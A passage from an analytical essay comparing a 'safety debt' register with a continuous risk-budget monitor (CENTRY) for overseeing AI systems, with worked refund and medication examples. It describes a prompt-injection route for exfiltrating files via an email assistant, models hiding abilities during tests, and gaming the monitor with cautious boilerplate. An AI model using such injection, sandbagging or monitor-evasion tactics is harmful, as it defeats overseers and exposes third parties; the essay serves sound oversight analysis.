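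Safety debt should also be harder to manage than technical debt, for four reasons:

- Capabilities and the settings in which people use them change unpredictably.
- Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem.
- The harm falls largely on third parties.
- Attackers, and AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap.

The definition also assumes that somebody knows which approach a system needs, but experts often disagree about this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models. If two developers have identical safeguards, the one that sets itself a higher standard could therefore report a larger debt.

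### Debt cards and the containment test

The register would consist of "debt cards", each linking a safety claim to the evidence for it and the decisions that depend on it. This makes it easier to notice when a decision depends on outdated evidence. Suppose a developer approves a product in March because testers could not get past its filters, then replaces the underlying model in June. The March test is now weak evidence, and a reader of the card could see that the approval still depends on it. Wallich and Douglas consider this attention to how evidence degrades an advantage over existing approaches.

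They also propose a containment test. Harm is containable if it takes longer to occur than to detect and mitigate:

time for harm to occur > time to detect it + time to mitigate it

The test is useful because it replaces a vague assurance that staff monitor a system with a comparison of two times. A developer should apply it to slow cases, because averages can hide failures. Suppose a harm takes three days to occur, and detection and mitigation together take one day in nine cases out of ten and 11 days in the tenth. The system would pass on its average of two days, even though one case in ten is not containable.

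Detection times also have the same bias as repair times for software flaws, since they leave out problems nobody has found. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January breach that its first search had missed, so a detection time calculated in June from known breaches would have left it out. Attackers also make it unreliable to estimate the time to damage from past accidents. Those accidents may have taken days to do damage, but an attacker who has studied the monitoring can choose a faster method or wait for a weekend.

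### When a chatbot becomes an agent

Wallich and Douglas illustrate the register with a chatbot that becomes a tool-using agent. The change matters because the agent can act without a person carrying out its suggestions. In an invented case, a developer sells a customer-support assistant to 50 online shops. The original chatbot explains how to return goods, and the new agent can also pay refunds.

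| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Staff can correct a wrong answer before it costs the customer money | Staff can stop a wrong refund before the money leaves |
| Evidence | Staff review conversations every day | The same daily review |
| Time for harm to occur | About five days, when the customer posts the parcel | Less than a minute |
| Time to detect and mitigate | Two days | Two days |
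| Containable? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Release | Hold back the refund tool |

The decision changes because the agent's mistakes take effect before anyone can look at them, so evidence that was good enough for the chatbot no longer supports the claim. This is true even though the review process has not become worse and the agent may make fewer mistakes than the chatbot did.

The developer could fix this by detecting mistakes within seconds, which might be difficult, or by delaying the harm. If shops held every refund for three days, the two-day review would be fast enough again. Honest customers would wait longer for their money, but the developer would not need a better model.

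If the developer released the agent anyway, the debt would grow with sales. Suppose an approval step for refunds costs €30,000 to build before launch, and adding it later costs another €2,000 for each shop already using the agent. Once 50 shops have connected, adding the step costs €130,000, of which €100,000 is interest. If each shop pays up to 100 refunds a day of at most €200, a thief could take €40,000 from a shop during the two days before staff stop the theft. The exposure therefore grows from €40,000 with one shop to €2 million with 50, even though the model is the same and there may have been no thefts.

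### Whether gaps can be added up

Wallich and Douglas consider the "bottom-up aggregation of safety gaps" a strength of the register. Collecting the cards in one place would help, but a single total could mislead because gaps interact.

Suppose strangers can plant hidden instructions in the emails an AI office assistant reads, and the assistant can send emails without approval. Together, these gaps let a stranger have private files emailed out of the company. But someone who assessed each gap on the assumption that the other safeguard worked would find little exposure in either. If the assistant needed approval, staff would catch the outgoing message, and if strangers couldn't plant instructions, they couldn't tell the assistant what to send.

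Although the cards' totals would understate the danger, they would overstate the cost of removing it. If blocking hidden instructions costs €50,000 and requiring approval costs €20,000, the cards total €70,000, even though requiring approval alone would stop this theft.

Repairs can also interact. Sculley and colleagues describe machine learning with the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because changing one input or setting can affect how a model uses all the others. They also point out that improving one part of a combined system can make the whole less accurate. For example, if two filters each miss 10% of attacks, independently of each other, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the developer then improves one filter so that it misses only 5%, but the other filter also misses all of those attacks, 5% get past both. The developer could close the card for the improved filter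 even though five times as many attacks now succeed.

A register could account for some combined risks by linking cards whose gaps combine and recording exposure for each route to harm, but someone would still have to think of each combination. With 20 gaps, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check.

### Gaps with no known fix

The cost of closing a gap is hard to estimate if nobody knows how to close it. Suppose a developer has no reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding abilities during tests. The developer could estimate the cost of a year's research, but the research might fail. Leaving the cost blank would be worse if a spreadsheet counted the blank as zero, because the hardest gap to close would add nothing to the debt.

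The cost of closing a gap sometimes has an upper limit. A gap is the difference between the protection a system has and the protection it needs, so a developer can also close it by reducing the need. If removing the refund tool would cost €500,000 a year in lost sales, closing the gap costs at most that much a year, even if no one finds a better solution. A developer cannot do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

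Wallich and Douglas acknowledge that some gaps depend on unsolved science and argue that their framework treats uncertainty better than existing approaches. That could be true if developers may write "no known fix" on a card but must still estimate the exposure, since the harm from a gap does not depend on whether anyone knows how to close it. The framework would lose this advantage if developers had to turn every gap into one sum of money.

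### Who would fill in the cards

When a company puts off rewriting messy code, its own programmers usually do the extra work later. Wallich and Douglas recognise that safety debt is different because most of the harm falls on others. In the refund example, closing the gap would cost the developer €130,000. If it expected to lose only €50,000 of its own money by leaving the gap open, it would be €80,000 better off, even though the shops could lose €2 million. It would also have a reason to understate the gap.

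The proposal's main protection against this seems to be the card's structure. A manager who approves a release has to connect the decision to a claim and its evidence, so an auditor can later ask why the evidence seemed good enough. This should discourage careless approvals, but it does much less to discourage deliberate understatement if only the developer reads the register, because other people still bear the consequences.

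A developer can also omit a gap from the register in good faith. Anthropic ran no weapons filters on its contractors' platforms for 11 months because it had not thought of those platforms as a source of risk. A register would have revealed the gap only if filling it in had required someone to check where the filters were running. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also found uneven adoption of existing documents, such as the "model cards" that describe a model's intended uses and limits. Adoption of voluntary debt cards would probably be just as uneven.

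### A monitor with a risk budget

A monitor that continuously estimates risk would not have to wait for someone to rewrite a card. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe one that watches an AI system in use and intervenes when its estimated risk gets too high. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among three parts of the system:

total risk ≈ dataset risk + hardware risk + model risk

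Each part has a risk budget, which is the most risk it may carry at any given time. This makes the budget more like a debt ceiling than a limit on yearly spending. Suppose the three parts have budgets of 4, 2 and 4 units and estimated risks of 5, 1 and 2. The total risk of 8 is within the combined budget of 10, but the monitor should still intervene because the first part, the dataset, has exceeded its own budget.

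Nobody can observe the three risks directly. CENTRY treats them as hidden states and infers them from what goes into the AI system and what comes out, in a repeating cycle:

1. Predict the next exchange between the AI system and its surroundings.
2. Measure how surprising the actual exchange was.
3. Infer the hidden risk of each part from the history so far.
4. Choose an intervention if a part is over its limit, such as blocking a data source, restricting computing power or requiring human approval.
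5. Update the monitor's own model and begin again.

CENTRY tracks the conversation with one fast-changing state and the risks with three slow ones, so a single odd exchange should not register as a lasting fault. The slow states start from prior judgements, such as how trustworthy a dataset's sources are. Training can also use past cases in which investigators have linked a system's behaviour to a cause. New cases that the monitor identifies stay provisional until other evidence supports them.

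### The medication example

Banerjee and Raju work through a hypothetical example and report no experiments. In the example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies, without citing a source, that no special review or monitoring is needed.

The monitor had assigned a 4% probability to such a confident, unsupported reply. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the reply scored −ln(0.04), or about 3.2. The alert level is 2.5, so the monitor flags any reply with a probability below about 8%. Surprise alone does not trigger an intervention, because an unusual reply may be harmless and a dangerous one may be routine.

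The intervention depends on each part's risk rating, which in this example is the probability that a hidden risk score is above zero:

| Part | Rating | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 97.7% | 30% |
| Hardware | 1.1% | 20% |
| Model | 3.6% | 20% |

Because the dataset's rating is above 90%, the monitor applies the strongest option, which blocks an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The monitor then predicts that the rating will fall to about 2%. All of these values, including the effect of the intervention, are assumptions, so the example illustrates how CENTRY would work but is not evidence that it works.

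The rating in the example also handles uncertainty oddly, falling as uncertainty grows even though a very high risk score becomes more likely. The dataset's risk score has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a rating of 97.7%. If the standard deviation were 1, the rating would drop to about 69% and the monitor would choose a milder intervention. Banerjee and Raju leave the choice of formula open, so another version could respond to uncertainty more cautiously.

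### What CENTRY assumes

Banerjee and Raju prove 28 theorems about CENTRY, including some that give conditions under which every risk stays within budget. The conditions are demanding. For example, an operator who wants to be 95% sure that all three risks will stay within budget for the next 100 steps can allow a total failure probability of only 5%. Spread evenly over the 300 combinations of risk and step, that is about one in 6,000 for each.

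The monitor's probability estimates must also be accurate to within that margin. If they could be too low by one in 1,000, this guarantee would not apply, however low the estimates were. A tester would need about 18,000 independent trials without a failure to confirm a failure rate below one in 6,000 with 95% confidence. This assumes the tester can recognise a failure, but CENTRY's risks are hidden.

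The proofs also require interventions that work, and the result for the system's total risk requires a limit on how much the parts interact. Such interactions also make debt cards hard to add up. Even telling the parts apart can be hard, because an overconfident answer might come from a poor data source or from a new version of the model. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal the cause. They suggest changing one part at a time in controlled tests and checking that the matching rating moves while the others stay fairly steady. A monitor that failed this test would be little help in deciding what to fix.

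A risk budget for each system also doesn't limit the number of systems. If 50 shops each run an agent with a budget of €10,000 in expected harm, total expected harm can reach €500,000. With 500 shops, it can reach €5 million while every agent stays within budget. A regulator worried about the total would still need to count the agents.

### A written judgement or a running estimate

A register can include a danger that has never affected a system's behaviour. The developer of the refund agent can see that an approval step is missing before the agent has paid any refunds. CENTRY infers risk from behaviour and prior judgements, so it would be more likely to miss the absent step, but it could detect within one exchange that a data source had become unreliable. It could also miss a fault present during the baseline period, when the monitor learns what behaviour is normal. If an assistant has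 always been overconfident, another overconfident answer is not surprising, and the monitor would need earlier evidence to identify it as risky.

People could manipulate a register mainly through wording and judgement. A developer could lower the standard of protection it says a system needs, which would reduce the recorded debt without fixing anything. It could enter an optimistic detection time to pass the containment test. If regulators watched the number of open cards, it could combine ten gaps on one card. These methods resemble the accounting devices governments use to reduce their reported debt.

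The operator of a continuous estimate can change it by raising a budget, starting from more favourable assumptions or choosing a convenient baseline period, even though the estimate looks more objective. The operator can also train the AI system to score well on the monitor. In the medication example, a reply belongs to the cautious group if it has any one of several features, such as a citation or a request for a clinician's review. The monitor does not check whether the medical content is correct. A developer could therefore lower the assistant's rating by adding "please check this with a colleague" to every answer, including the wrong ones.

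An auditor could look for this by planting known errors behind cautious wording and checking whether the rating rises. A register is harder to test this way because its auditor would have to find gaps that nobody wrote down.
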